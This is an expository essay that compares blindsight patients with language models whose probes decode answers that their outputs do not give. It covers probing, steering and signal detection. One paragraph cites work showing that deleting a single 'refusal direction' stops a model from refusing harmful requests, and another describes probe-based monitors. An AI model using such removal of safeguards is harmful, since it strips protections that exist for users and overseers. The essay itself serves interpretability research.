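# Recognizing without acting: what dissociations in the brain can and cannot teach about controlling AI through interpretability

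## What it means to represent, report and act on a state

In neuropsychology, a dissociation occurs when a person loses one ability but keeps a closely related one. Neuropsychologists have long used dissociations to work out which abilities depend on separate processes in the brain. Researchers have found seemingly similar patterns in language models, where they can find a fact in a model's internal activity even though the model's output shows no trace of it.

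A patient known as DB had damage to his primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and did not acknowledge seeing anything in part of his visual field. In the 1970s the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues flashed lights in that blind region and asked DB to guess where they had appeared. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* reports that his eye movements followed the lights only weakly, but his pointing followed them closely, and he could tell an X from an O well above chance when he had to choose between them. This condition is now called blindsight.

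Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested the small language model Qwen3-0.6B on 1,200 candidate conclusions to logical arguments, asking whether each one followed. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES every time. However, a simple classifier fitted to its internal activity scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

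Both cases are naturally described as knowledge that is present in the system but goes unused. For AI, this raises a practical question: if a developer can find a state inside a model that marks a medical case as dangerous or a place name as invented, does finding it give the developer control over what the model then does? And do the neurological cases clarify that question or mislead?

### Four things that "knowing" runs together

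A state is *decodable* if an outside observer can predict some fact from the system's internal activity. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields talk about representation, describes this as carrying information. This is a weak requirement, since even a person's heart rate represents how excited they are in this sense. The signals that leave the retina already contain the identity of an object in view, but a simple decoder cannot extract it until later stages of the visual system have reworked them. Whether a state is decodable therefore depends on the decoder. In work on language models, the decoder is usually linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activity with a cutoff.

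A system *uses* a state if changing the state would change what the system does next. Correlation cannot establish this because, as *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) explains, two variables may move together when both depend on a third. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from human vision. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. Direct interference gives better evidence, but it can also mislead. Abruptly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately impairs the bird's singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disturbed circuits downstream, which made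 the region look more necessary than it was.

A system can *report* a state if it can describe the state, and does so because it is in that state. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but it may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) excludes such cases by requiring that the state cause the description through internal processing, not through text the model has already produced. A system can also use a state without reporting it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a language model's behaviour and could still be decoded at the point where the answer formed, but questions about it drew no more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

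Finally, a state may or may not lead to a *fitting action*, which requires more than the state being used. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. All the visual information is present and drives the arm, but to the wrong place.

Weiskrantz designed his experiments to separate report from action. After each forced choice, in which the patient had to pick an option even if it felt like guessing, the patient pressed what Weiskrantz called "commentary keys" to indicate whether he had seen the stimulus, according to *A little history goes a long way*. Visual information guided DB's choices but not his reports. The experiment on Qwen3-0.6B has no equivalent of the commentary keys. The model's one-word answer is both its report and its action, so the result can show only that the information did not shape the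 answer.

A gap between these abilities is called a dissociation, and it can be single or double. If a stroke leaves someone able to add but not multiply, that is a single dissociation. It suggests that adding and multiplying use separate processes, but multiplication may just be harder and need more of one damaged faculty. A second patient who can multiply but not add is hard to explain that way. Together, the two patients show a double dissociation, a term Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955. This is stronger evidence for separate processes, but it doesn't prove that they exist.

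### How text becomes activations and scores

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + A_ℓ + M_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. A_ℓ is the output of the layer's attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and M_ℓ is the output of its feed-forward block, which processes each token position separately. The running total is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel in which the vector at any depth equals the original input vector plus everything the layers have added so far. In Gemma 2-2B, a small model from Google, the vector holds 2,304 numbers and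 passes through 26 layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*.

After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a stored row of weights for every token in its vocabulary. Each product is a *logit*, the output score of one possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the simplest way of generating text picks the highest. If only two answers matter, the quantity to watch is the *logit margin*:

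m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u · h_L

where h_L is the final vector and u is the row for YES minus the row for NO. As Villuri and colleagues point out, a model that may choose only between those two tokens gives an answer that depends on the sign of m and on nothing else. A long vector goes in and one number decides. Whatever part of the final vector lies at right angles to u makes no difference to the answer, however easily an observer could decode it. *Represented but misread* (2026) accordingly treats a model's judgment as two steps, an encoding of the text into an internal representation and a readout of that representation into an answer. Information can survive the first step and drop out at the second.

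### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts some fact from a model's activations. In the linear case it computes

ŷ = g(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and g turns the result into a prediction. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, for instance sentences marked true or false, and record h at one layer. They then adjust w and b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The model itself does not change. The test is on fresh examples, and how fresh they are matters. Villuri and colleagues had arguments with 30 different logical structures; they trained each probe on 29 structures and tested it on the one left out, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern of argument.

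A successful probe shows less than early work on probing assumed. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that the model and the probe learn in two separate steps. Researchers train the probe on recorded activations without using the model's original task, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

Sometimes a probe learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) checks for this by comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task and a control task. The real task was to label every word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control task, each word in the vocabulary was given a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels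 had no connection to grammar, so a probe could succeed only by memorising them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. A linear probe scored almost the same on the real task, at 97.2%, but only 71.2% on the control task. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. The linear probe's higher selectivity is a good reason to prefer simple probes, although its score on the control task shows that it still memorised many of the labels.

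In other cases the information is in the activations but the model does not need it. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues built training data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations, by repeatedly training probes and deleting the directions they found, and then measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. High probe accuracy did not guarantee a large drop. A small drop does not prove that the model made no use of the property, because, as Barez and colleagues note, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Other evidence suggests that models do use some of the information probes find. When Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for singular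 and plural to adjust a model's activations, the model improved on sentences that test whether verbs agree with their subjects.

*Steering* changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a vector:

h′ = h + αd

The vector d sets the direction of the push and the number α its strength. Every later layer then works on the altered stream. A common way to get d is to average the activations over examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average over examples that do not. Another is to use the probe's weights, w. Any strong enough push will disturb a model, so experiments need controls. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) repeats the push with 100 random directions of the same length. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares directions when their side effects are equal, measured by how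 far each push shifts the model's predictions on unrelated sentences.

### Sensitivity, criterion and AUC

Many of the experiments, on people and on models, rely on yes-or-no answers, which depend on both the subject's sensitivity and its criterion. Suppose that every trial produces some amount of internal evidence, higher on average when a signal is present, and that the subject says yes whenever the evidence passes a certain level, called the *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the difference between the average evidence with a signal and the average without one, measured in standard deviations. The textbook model assumes that the evidence is normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both cases.

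A subject with a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the two averages says yes to 84% of signals (the hit rate) and to 16% of blanks. If the criterion rises by two standard deviations, these figures fall to 16% and about 0.1%. If it instead drops by three from its original position, the subject says yes to practically every signal and to 98% of blanks. Sensitivity is the same in all three cases. *Brain-Stimulation Induced Blindsight* explains that blindsight experiments usually measure awareness with a yes-no question, and that some researchers argue this kind of response bias can produce the appearance of vision without awareness.

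The *AUC* takes the criterion out. The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of the hit rate against the rate of false alarms as the criterion moves through its whole range. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It also equals the proportion correct in a forced choice between two options, provided that one positive and one negative case appear side by side. A subject who always picks the case with more evidence is right exactly when the positive case has more. In the textbook model,

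AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a d′ of 2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92.

The proviso matters because "forced choice" often means something else in work on language models. A model that must answer YES or NO about a single conclusion is given only one case, so its answer still depends on a criterion. This is how Qwen3-0.6B could score exactly 50% on the same trials on which the probe reached an AUC of 0.964.

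### From finding a state to changing behaviour

The disputed inference is that if we can find where a behaviour is represented in a model, we can change the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues call this a central aspiration of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour. In terms of directions, the first premise is that an observer has found a direction w such that w · h distinguishes cases where some state is present from cases where it is absent. The second is that the model's behaviour depends on that state. The conclusion is that adding αw to the activations will change the behaviour in the intended way.

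The argument for controlling AI through interpretability has some successes behind it. Galeone and colleagues cite 2024 work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and showed that deleting it stops a model from refusing harmful requests. But the argument requires that the model use the state, not just that the state can be decoded. It also rests on what Galeone and colleagues call a hidden premise, that the direction that detects a behaviour is the same, or nearly the same, as the direction that controls it.

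A small example shows why the premise does not always hold. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, where the first is a truth signal plus some noise and the second is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the true and false cases differ on average only in the first number, along (1, 0). Steering with the detector's weights would therefore also change the second number, which has nothing to do with truth and may matter for something else. Sadeghi and Becker give a general formula in which the best linear detector is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the two averages and Σ describes how the activations vary within each class. Correcting for Σ improves the reading but can turn the detector away from Δμ.

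A weaker claim is that finding a state lets people *monitor* it. They can run the probe alongside the model and, when its score passes a threshold, block the answer or hand the case to a person. The probe must be able to decode the state on new inputs as well as on those used to train it, and somebody must choose a sensible threshold. The model need not use the state, because the people monitoring it act on the probe's score.

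## Blindsight: correct guesses about things a patient denies seeing

Most signals from the eyes pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head. V1 on each side of the brain serves the opposite half of the visual field. If a stroke or injury destroys V1 on one side, the person can't see the opposite half of the visual field with either eye, even though both eyes are healthy. Neurologists call this hemianopia. They map it by perimetry, in which the patient looks at a central point and presses a button whenever a spot of light appears elsewhere.

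In 1973 Pöppel, Held and Frost asked patients with this kind of damage to look toward lights in the blind area. According to *Behavioral Consequences and Cortical Reorganization in Homonymous Hemianopia*, the patients could do this on command but maintained that they had not noticed the light and had only been guessing. Weiskrantz and colleagues published their experiments on DB the following year.

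DB, the founding case, is hard to interpret. Phillips notes in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that metal clips in DB's brain have kept anyone from mapping his lesion properly, and that he later seems to have recovered some real sight. DB could tell an X from an O, but this did not mean that he saw shapes. When Weiskrantz matched the orientations of the lines in two figures, DB did no better than chance, and he could not tell a triangle with straight sides from one with curved sides.

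Much of the later argument rests on another patient, GY. A traffic accident when he was eight destroyed nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere, and he has regarded himself as blind on the right ever since, apart from a small region around the centre of gaze. In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a small black circle in his blind field during one of two short intervals and asked him which one. When GY knew where the circle might appear, he was right on 98% of trials at one location and 97% at another, but he reported awareness on 65% and 62% of those trials.

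Phillips cites these figures as evidence of awareness, since GY was supposedly blind but said he was "seeing a lot". But at the first location, GY was also usually right when he reported no awareness. Out of every 100 trials there, he answered 98 correctly and reported awareness on 65. Even if both errors fell among the other 35 trials, he was right on 33 of them.

### Routes around the primary visual cortex

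If V1 is gone, visual information must reach the rest of the brain another way. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) reviews two possible routes. In the first, some cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus connect directly to later visual areas, notably the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion. The second runs through the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, and then the pulvinar, a relay deep in the brain.

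Experiments on monkeys support a role for both the lateral geniculate nucleus and the pulvinar in blindsight. Temporarily inactivating the lateral geniculate nucleus in animals without V1 abolished their responses to stimuli in the blind field. In two macaques, suppressing the pulvinar, or blocking its input from the superior colliculus, worsened blindsight. The evidence in people is mostly correlational. Brain scans of 17 patients with V1 damage showed intact connections from the lateral geniculate nucleus to MT in every patient who had blindsight. This is consistent with the connection being necessary, but nobody has tested that by switching it off in a person.

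Many patients with hemianopia show no blindsight. *Pulvinar Lesions Disrupt Fear-Related Implicit Visual Processing in Hemianopic Patients* (2018) tested 12 of them, some with damage to the pulvinar and some without. In two-choice tasks, they had to detect a stimulus or judge an emotion, a gender or a geometrical shape. Every score fell between 44% and 55%, and none differed reliably from chance. A theory of blindsight therefore has to explain what a few unusual people can do, and some of the disagreement below comes from how much weight to give one patient, GY.

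### The criterion objection

Researchers suspected that such guesses depend on faint conscious vision before blindsight was discovered. In 1898 Boris Sidis reported that people who said they could not make out a distant or dim stimulus still guessed its identity well above chance, and he inferred a "secondary subwaking self" that perceived what the waking self missed. Charles Eriksen and others later proposed that people had consciously seen the stimulus, but too weakly to say they had seen it. Campion, Latto and Smith applied the same reasoning to blindsight in 1983, and Phillips has defended it most thoroughly.

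The argument is that the result of perimetry, a yes-no test, depends on the patient's criterion for saying yes, while the result of a forced choice between two intervals does not. A patient could therefore fail the yes-no test and pass the forced choice with the same vision. If so, the different results give no reason to think that the vision is unconscious.

Some numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that the internal evidence averages 0 when there is no light and 1.5 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, and that the patient says "yes" only when the evidence exceeds 3. Then:

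P(yes, light present) = 1 − Φ(3 − 1.5) ≈ 0.07

P(yes, no light) = 1 − Φ(3) ≈ 0.001

P(correct, two intervals) = Φ(1.5/√2) ≈ 0.86

In perimetry, this patient misses 93 lights out of 100 and appears blind. In the forced choice, the evidence from the interval with the light exceeds the evidence from the blank interval by 1.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √2, so the patient picks correctly 86% of the time. On about 93% of the forced-choice trials, the evidence stays below 3 in both intervals, so the patient would deny seeing anything but would still choose correctly on about 85% of those trials.

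GY's criterion was nearly as strict as the imaginary patient's. Azzopardi and Cowey, in *Blindsight and visual awareness* (1998), measured it from the midpoint between the two averages. On that scale, the imaginary patient's criterion is 2.25. According to Phillips, GY's was 1.87 in the yes-no test and close to 0 when he had to guess on every trial where he did not see a stimulus. With a d′ of only 1 and a criterion of 1.87, he would say "yes" to about 9% of lights but score 76% in forced choice.

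Healthy people also tend to answer cautiously when a stimulus is barely visible, and Phillips argues that GY had further reasons to be cautious about saying he saw something. His remaining vision had no colour, shape or objects, so "seeing" may have struck him as the wrong word. He had also spent decades as a research subject known for responding without awareness, and he read the papers about himself.

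GY's responses depended on how the question was worded. Stoerig and Barth mapped his blind field twice with the same bright spots. He hardly responded outside the centre when asked to press a button if he saw something, but he responded across substantial parts of the blind field when asked to press if he was "aware" of something. In another experiment he volunteered that his awareness score for some faint stimuli should be "minus one or minus two". Phillips takes this as a sign that some of what GY called unawareness was really very dim awareness.

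### Measuring sensitivity twice

If GY differed from other people only in his criterion, his sensitivity in a yes-no test should predict his sensitivity in forced choice. In the textbook model, d′ should be √2 times as high in two-interval forced choice as in a yes-no test, because two intervals double the separation between the alternatives but multiply the noise by only √2. Azzopardi and Cowey tested this prediction in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?* (1997). GY's sensitivity in forced choice was significantly higher than his yes-no result predicted, but the healthy controls' sensitivity was not.

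Their 1998 experiments narrowed the finding to stationary targets. According to Brogaard and Gatzia's *Blindsight Is Unconscious Perception* (2023), stationary striped patterns produced the gap at all four levels of contrast tested, but moving bars and clusters of dots did not. A strict criterion was therefore enough to explain GY's results for moving targets but not for stationary ones.

Phillips's answer draws on a later suggestion by Azzopardi and Cowey themselves. The usual calculation assumes that the criterion stays put. If it instead drifts from trial to trial with a standard deviation of σ, the drift acts like extra noise in the yes-no test:

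d′ measured = d′ / √(1 + σ²)

With σ equal to 1, a true d′ of 1.5 would be measured as 1.06. A choice between two intervals avoids this problem because the patient compares the intervals with each other. Azzopardi and Cowey also found that GY's answer on one trial influenced his answer on the next, as would happen if his criterion were poorly regulated. Phillips adds that the √2 rule has failed in some studies of ordinary vision.

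Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* (2021), reply that those failures may come from poor estimates of yes-no sensitivity. When Azzopardi and Cowey estimated it with a fuller method, the rule held in GY's sighted field and for motion in his blind field. Michel and Lau accept that the criterion may have drifted, but ask why it drifted only for static targets. Phillips suggests that people with blindsight rely on their good side in daily life and so never gain the experience that would steady their judgments. That should apply to moving targets too, unless GY made more everyday use of motion in his blind field, and there is no evidence that he did. Michel and Lau propose that people who consciously see a stimulus can anchor their answers to what they see, while GY had no such anchor for static targets. This fits the pattern, but like Phillips's suggestion,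 it is a conjecture about why the criterion drifted.

The gap between the two tests that GY showed also appears in monkeys. Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, removed V1 on one side in two macaques. In the forced-choice test, the monkeys had to look at whichever of two positions held a light, and they were right on 93.8% and 92.4% of trials. In the yes-no test, they had to look at the light if there was one and otherwise keep still. They found the same lights only 50.6% and 58.3% of the time, although their forced-choice scores predicted about 88% and 85%. They showed no such shortfall with faint lights on the healthy side. Yoshida and Isa also varied how often a light appeared, to measure sensitivity separately from bias, and sensitivity was still lower in the yes-no test.

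Both monkeys leaned toward "yes" in the affected field, whereas GY leaned toward "no". Reluctance to say yes therefore cannot alone explain the gap, although a drifting criterion still could. A monkey working for juice chooses the action that earns the most juice, which may not be the same as reporting what it sees.

### Matched performance, unmatched awareness

Michel and Lau put more weight on a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who weakened the stimuli on GY's sighted side until he discriminated equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43% of sighted-side trials but only 3% of blind-side trials.

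Phillips argues that equal scores do not mean equal vision. A colour-blind driver can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop, while another driver can tell from its colour, so both are right even though they see different things. GY may likewise have reached the same score from much poorer experiences on his blind side, and judged those experiences more strictly.

GY also bet on his answers in this experiment. Critics could object to earlier betting studies because a cautious gambler may bet low on something he does see. Michel and Lau point out that here GY bet high equally often on both sides, so caution cannot explain the difference in reported awareness. On the blind side, however, his high bets matched his correct answers less closely. He seems to have known that he was doing well overall but to have been less able to tell which answers were correct. Phillips could attribute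 this to extra noise in judging an unfamiliar kind of experience, but Michel and Lau find it odd that years of practice had not corrected the problem.

The underlying disagreement is about what a criterion is. Phillips treats it as part of the response. On his view, the patient has the experience and decides whether to call it seeing. Michel and Lau propose a second, perceptual criterion, a level of sensory activity below which there is no experience to report. They observe that nerve cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when no elephant is present, yet people do not have faint elephant experiences as a result. They also cite an experiment in which directly manipulating V1 cells in mice shifted the animals' criterion with little effect on sensitivity. The changes came unpredictably from one presentation to the next, too fast for the mice to have adopted a new policy for answering.

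Phillips thinks one criterion explains the data more simply than two, and that the effects of wording and answer options are what one would expect if patients were adjusting their responses. Michel and Lau answer that if every shift in criterion counts as a shift in response, no experiment that matches sensitivity could show a difference in awareness. Their objection to the method is fair, but it does not show that GY's own criterion was perceptual, and the mouse experiment cannot show this either.

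### Giving patients more than two answers

A more direct approach is to let patients describe weak experiences. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested GR, a 31-year-old woman who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field after a haemorrhage. She had to identify a shape as a triangle, circle or square, and reported her awareness using either two options, "seen" and "not seen", or a four-step scale that healthy volunteers had helped to develop.

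When GR could only call each shape in her blind area seen or unseen, she called 26 of the 33 unseen and identified 12 of those 26. When she could rate her awareness on a four-point scale, she identified all 7 shapes she rated clear, 8 of the 11 she rated almost clear, 3 of the 12 she rated a weak glimpse, and none of the 3 she rated unseen. She identified 18 of the 33 shapes in both tests. Because her success on the second test rose with her reported awareness, Overgaard and colleagues concluded that she had degraded conscious vision and that, in the first test, she had set her threshold for calling a shape seen too high.

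The numbers are too small to support strong conclusions. Someone guessing at random among three shapes would get at least 12 out of 26 right about 12% of the time, so the two-answer test is weak evidence that GR had blindsight. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, also objected that the shapes appeared at 11 places and for three durations, so her "seen" trials may simply have been the easier ones.

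They ran a larger version with SL, whose left V1 had been completely destroyed by a stroke. For each feature, both experiments included 320 trials with the same stimuli, shown at the same place and for the same duration. The figures here exclude the second experiment's additional trials, which had either stimuli that were harder to tell apart or no stimulus. SL reported awareness on an average of 11% of trials in the two-answer experiment and 65% in the graded-scale experiment, where most of these reports were of brief glimpses. The table shows her accuracy, where 50% is chance and an asterisk marks a score reliably above it.

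| Feature | Two answers: "guessed" | Graded: no experience | Graded: brief glimpse | Graded: almost clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 56.9%* | 55.1% | 53.3% | – |
| Colour | 60.4%* | 50.2% | 51.2% | – |
| Contrast | 61.0%* | – | 65.5%* | 76.8%* |
| Moving grating | 53.3% | 52.8% | 48.4% | – |
| Moving bar | 55.3%* | 47.4% | 50.6% | – |

Mazzi and colleagues concluded that SL's blindsight disappeared once a graded scale gave her a better way to describe her experience. The data for contrast fit that reading. For colour, however, SL got 60% of her guesses right in the first experiment but only about 51% of all trials right in the second, with the same stimuli. If she was doing no better than chance, the scale cannot have revealed the awareness behind her earlier correct guesses. She was also reporting something different. In the first experiment she said whether she had perceived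 the feature or guessed it, while in the second she rated how clear her visual experience was, and a person could truthfully report a glimpse of something and still have to guess its colour.

Michel and Lau argue, against Phillips, that being aware that something appeared cannot explain a correct answer about what it was. Phillips cites the patient SL in support of his view, but SL reported a glimpse on most trials for several features that she could not discriminate.

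GY's colour judgments raise the same issue. In experiments by Alexander and Cowey, he named a blurred patch as red or green almost perfectly, but fell to chance when the patch was slowly uncovered or was already on the screen when he opened his eyes. He said that the sudden appearance of red gave him a stronger feeling than that of green. Brogaard and Gatzia argue that GY was aware of an event and worked out the colour from it without experiencing colour, and they compare this to telling Swedish football fans from Danish ones by their face paint. Phillips uses the same results to describe degraded conscious vision as a sense that one region stands out from its surroundings. Both accounts allow that GY felt something and that the feeling guided his answer, so his judgments are a poor example of choices made without any awareness.

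Some patients may show the reverse pattern. Derrien and colleagues describe people who accurately report sensing a stimulus in the blind field, deny that the sensation is visual, and do no better than chance in forced choice. Half the patients in one group showed this "blindsense" when given a scale that let them say they "felt" something without claiming to have seen it. Blindsense and blindsight together would make a double dissociation between awareness and discrimination, but researchers still dispute whether blindsense is real.

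### Which link is broken

On the traditional reading, information from the blind field reaches the systems that control pointing and choosing without producing any experience, so the patient who denies seeing anything is reporting accurately. Michel and Lau propose a perceptual criterion to explain how visual processing can occur without awareness. On Phillips's reading, the patient does have an experience but does not acknowledge it. The results for moving targets fit this reading well. The results for static targets, and the difference between 43% and 3% at matched performance, are harder for Phillips to explain, though he has an answer to each.

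On both readings, the visual information reaches the forced choice, but its use there is limited. Persaud and Cowey asked GY to name the position where a pattern had *not* appeared. With high-contrast patterns in his blind field, he wrongly chose the pattern's actual position 62% of the time, almost as often as when the task was to find it (64%). The information influenced his answer, but he could not use it to follow the instruction. Phillips suggests that GY answered as usual unless he saw the pattern, and that he rarely counted himself as seeing it because his standard for seeing was strict. On the traditional view, the information was never conscious, so GY could not use it flexibly.

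All of this evidence comes from the behavior of patients and monkeys. GY's answers showed that he could tell which interval held the circle, so nobody had to decode his brain activity to find out. His answers also establish that his brain used the information, which a classifier trained on scans of his visual cortex could not have shown.

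## A language model that can tell valid from invalid conclusions but always answers yes

The small model Qwen3-0.6B said YES to every conclusion that Villuri and colleagues showed it, so its answers, unlike GY's forced choices, gave no evidence that it could tell valid conclusions from invalid ones. Researchers can record every step of the model's computation and look for the point where the information is lost, whereas with a patient they have to infer what happens between the eye and the answer.

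### Making false conclusions

The arguments came from *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2025), a study of how a model's activations change as it reads a proof. Thirty logical structures, each written out on 20 topics, gave 600 arguments with one valid conclusion each. A language model then made an invalid version of each conclusion by changing one thing. It added or removed a negation in 527 cases, replaced part of the conclusion with something else from the premises in 46, and exchanged parts of two linked clauses in 27.

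Text written by a language model might carry traces of the model's style, so Villuri and colleagues also produced 503 invalid conclusions by fixed rules, such as changing "some" to "all". Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to those too. Listing NO before YES in the question made no difference. When they reversed the question so that YES was the right answer for invalid conclusions, the model still mostly answered YES, and 32 of its 40 NO answers were for invalid conclusions.

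The controls rule out several trivial explanations for the probe's success. Its AUC was at least 0.90 on each of the 30 structures, even though it was not trained on the structure being tested. Vocabulary explains only part of the result. Counting the words a conclusion shares with its premises gives an AUC of 0.759, and the probe still reached 0.897 on 73 invalid conclusions that had almost exactly the same words as the valid ones. The signal also develops across layers, with an AUC of at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16.

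Plausibility is harder to rule out, because a false sentence may look odd on its own. With the premises deleted from the input, a probe still scored 0.817, against 0.962 with the premises in place. On negated conclusions, it scored 0.933 from the sentence alone. Negations make up most of the main test, so the score of 0.964 on that test partly measures how odd a sentence looks. The best evidence that the model connects conclusions with premises comes from sentences in which two things swap roles. There the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, although this test had just 46 sentences.

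### The verdict reaches the output scores

Villuri and colleagues calculated the model's logit margin, its score for YES minus its score for NO, on every trial. The margin was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 88.7% of the time, a result that required no probe or training. But the margin was above zero on all 1,200 trials, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model always answered YES. Most of the information about validity therefore reaches the output and is lost only when the model compares the margin with zero.

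The obvious fix is to change the threshold that the margin must exceed for the answer to count as YES. Villuri and colleagues chose a threshold τ using 29 of the structures and tested it on the thirtieth. The best τ was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

The textbook model from signal detection predicts almost exactly this. An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.71, and the best accuracy comes from a threshold halfway between the two averages:

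accuracy = Φ(d′/2) = Φ(0.86) ≈ 0.80

The same formula gives 90% for the probe, whose actual accuracy was 89.8%. But the formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for valid and invalid conclusions, which is often untrue of language models. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested three models on factual questions and found unequal variability in all of them.

Someone who knows that half the conclusions are valid can find the threshold without labelled examples. Setting it at the median margin also gave 81% accuracy. Outside an experiment, though, people seldom know this proportion. The threshold also depends on the prompt's wording. When Villuri and colleagues reused it with a different wording, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two wordings produced similar biases, but 63% to 75% if the biases differed by two standard deviations.

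Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as fitting a threshold. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to about 82%, while the AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples reordered the conclusions somewhat (the rank correlation between the margins before and after was 0.79), but most of the improvement came from shifting the margins relative to zero. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold on the original margin could achieve, so the reasoning must have done more than shift the margins.

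The bias varies with wording in other models as well. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93, while the margin's AUC varied much less. This pattern did not hold when the model had to answer with arbitrary letters, "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one such arrangement, a 4-billion-parameter model had a margin AUC of 0.03, so it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which no choice of threshold can correct.

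Villuri and colleagues trace the bias to pretraining in small models, since the 0.6-billion-parameter model already leaned toward YES before it learned to follow instructions, while the 4-billion-parameter one did not. Other tests suggest that size is not the only factor. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most leaned toward No, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter model leaned in opposite directions. Steering could move the criterion, and so could retraining a model on its own steered answers, which did not significantly change sensitivity. Villuri and colleagues did not try to shift the bias by changing activations.

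### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the probe with the margin can show why a model's answers carry no information. The model's verdict is *miscalibrated* if the margin ranks the cases well but always falls on the same side of the threshold, in which case a new threshold should help. The verdict is *concealed* if a probe ranks the cases well but the margin does not, and recovering it requires access to the activations. If neither ranks them well, the verdict is *absent*, at least as far as a linear probe can detect.

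To check whether the comparison would correctly show an absence, Villuri and colleagues built a test with no clues in the candidate answers. An ant starts at a fixed point and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up, and the model is asked whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of some other path of the same length. A probe given only the stated position scored exactly 0.500.

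| Test and model size | Answers | Margin AUC | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0.6 billion | always YES | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Logic, 4 billion | 93.2% correct | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 84.8% correct | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Ant, 2–3 moves, 0.6 billion | always YES | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| Ant, 4–6 moves, 0.6 billion | always YES | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, neither measure detects much, as expected if the model cannot follow the ant that far. On the shorter paths, the model seems to work out part of the answer. In the textbook model, the best threshold would get about 56% right using a margin with this AUC and about 65% using the probe. The margin therefore misses more than half of the small signal, unlike in the logic test. This case is closer to concealment, so a stuck answer may not always be a calibration problem.

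Both the margin and the probe are near their ceiling in the larger models, and the probe's advantage in the logic test shrinks from 0.076 to 0.010 and then 0.008. The 8-billion-parameter model still answers less accurately than the 4-billion-parameter one, but the threshold is not the cause here. The larger model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 replies. When it could choose only between those two words, it was right 94.3% of the time, and fitting a threshold did not improve on that (94.2%).

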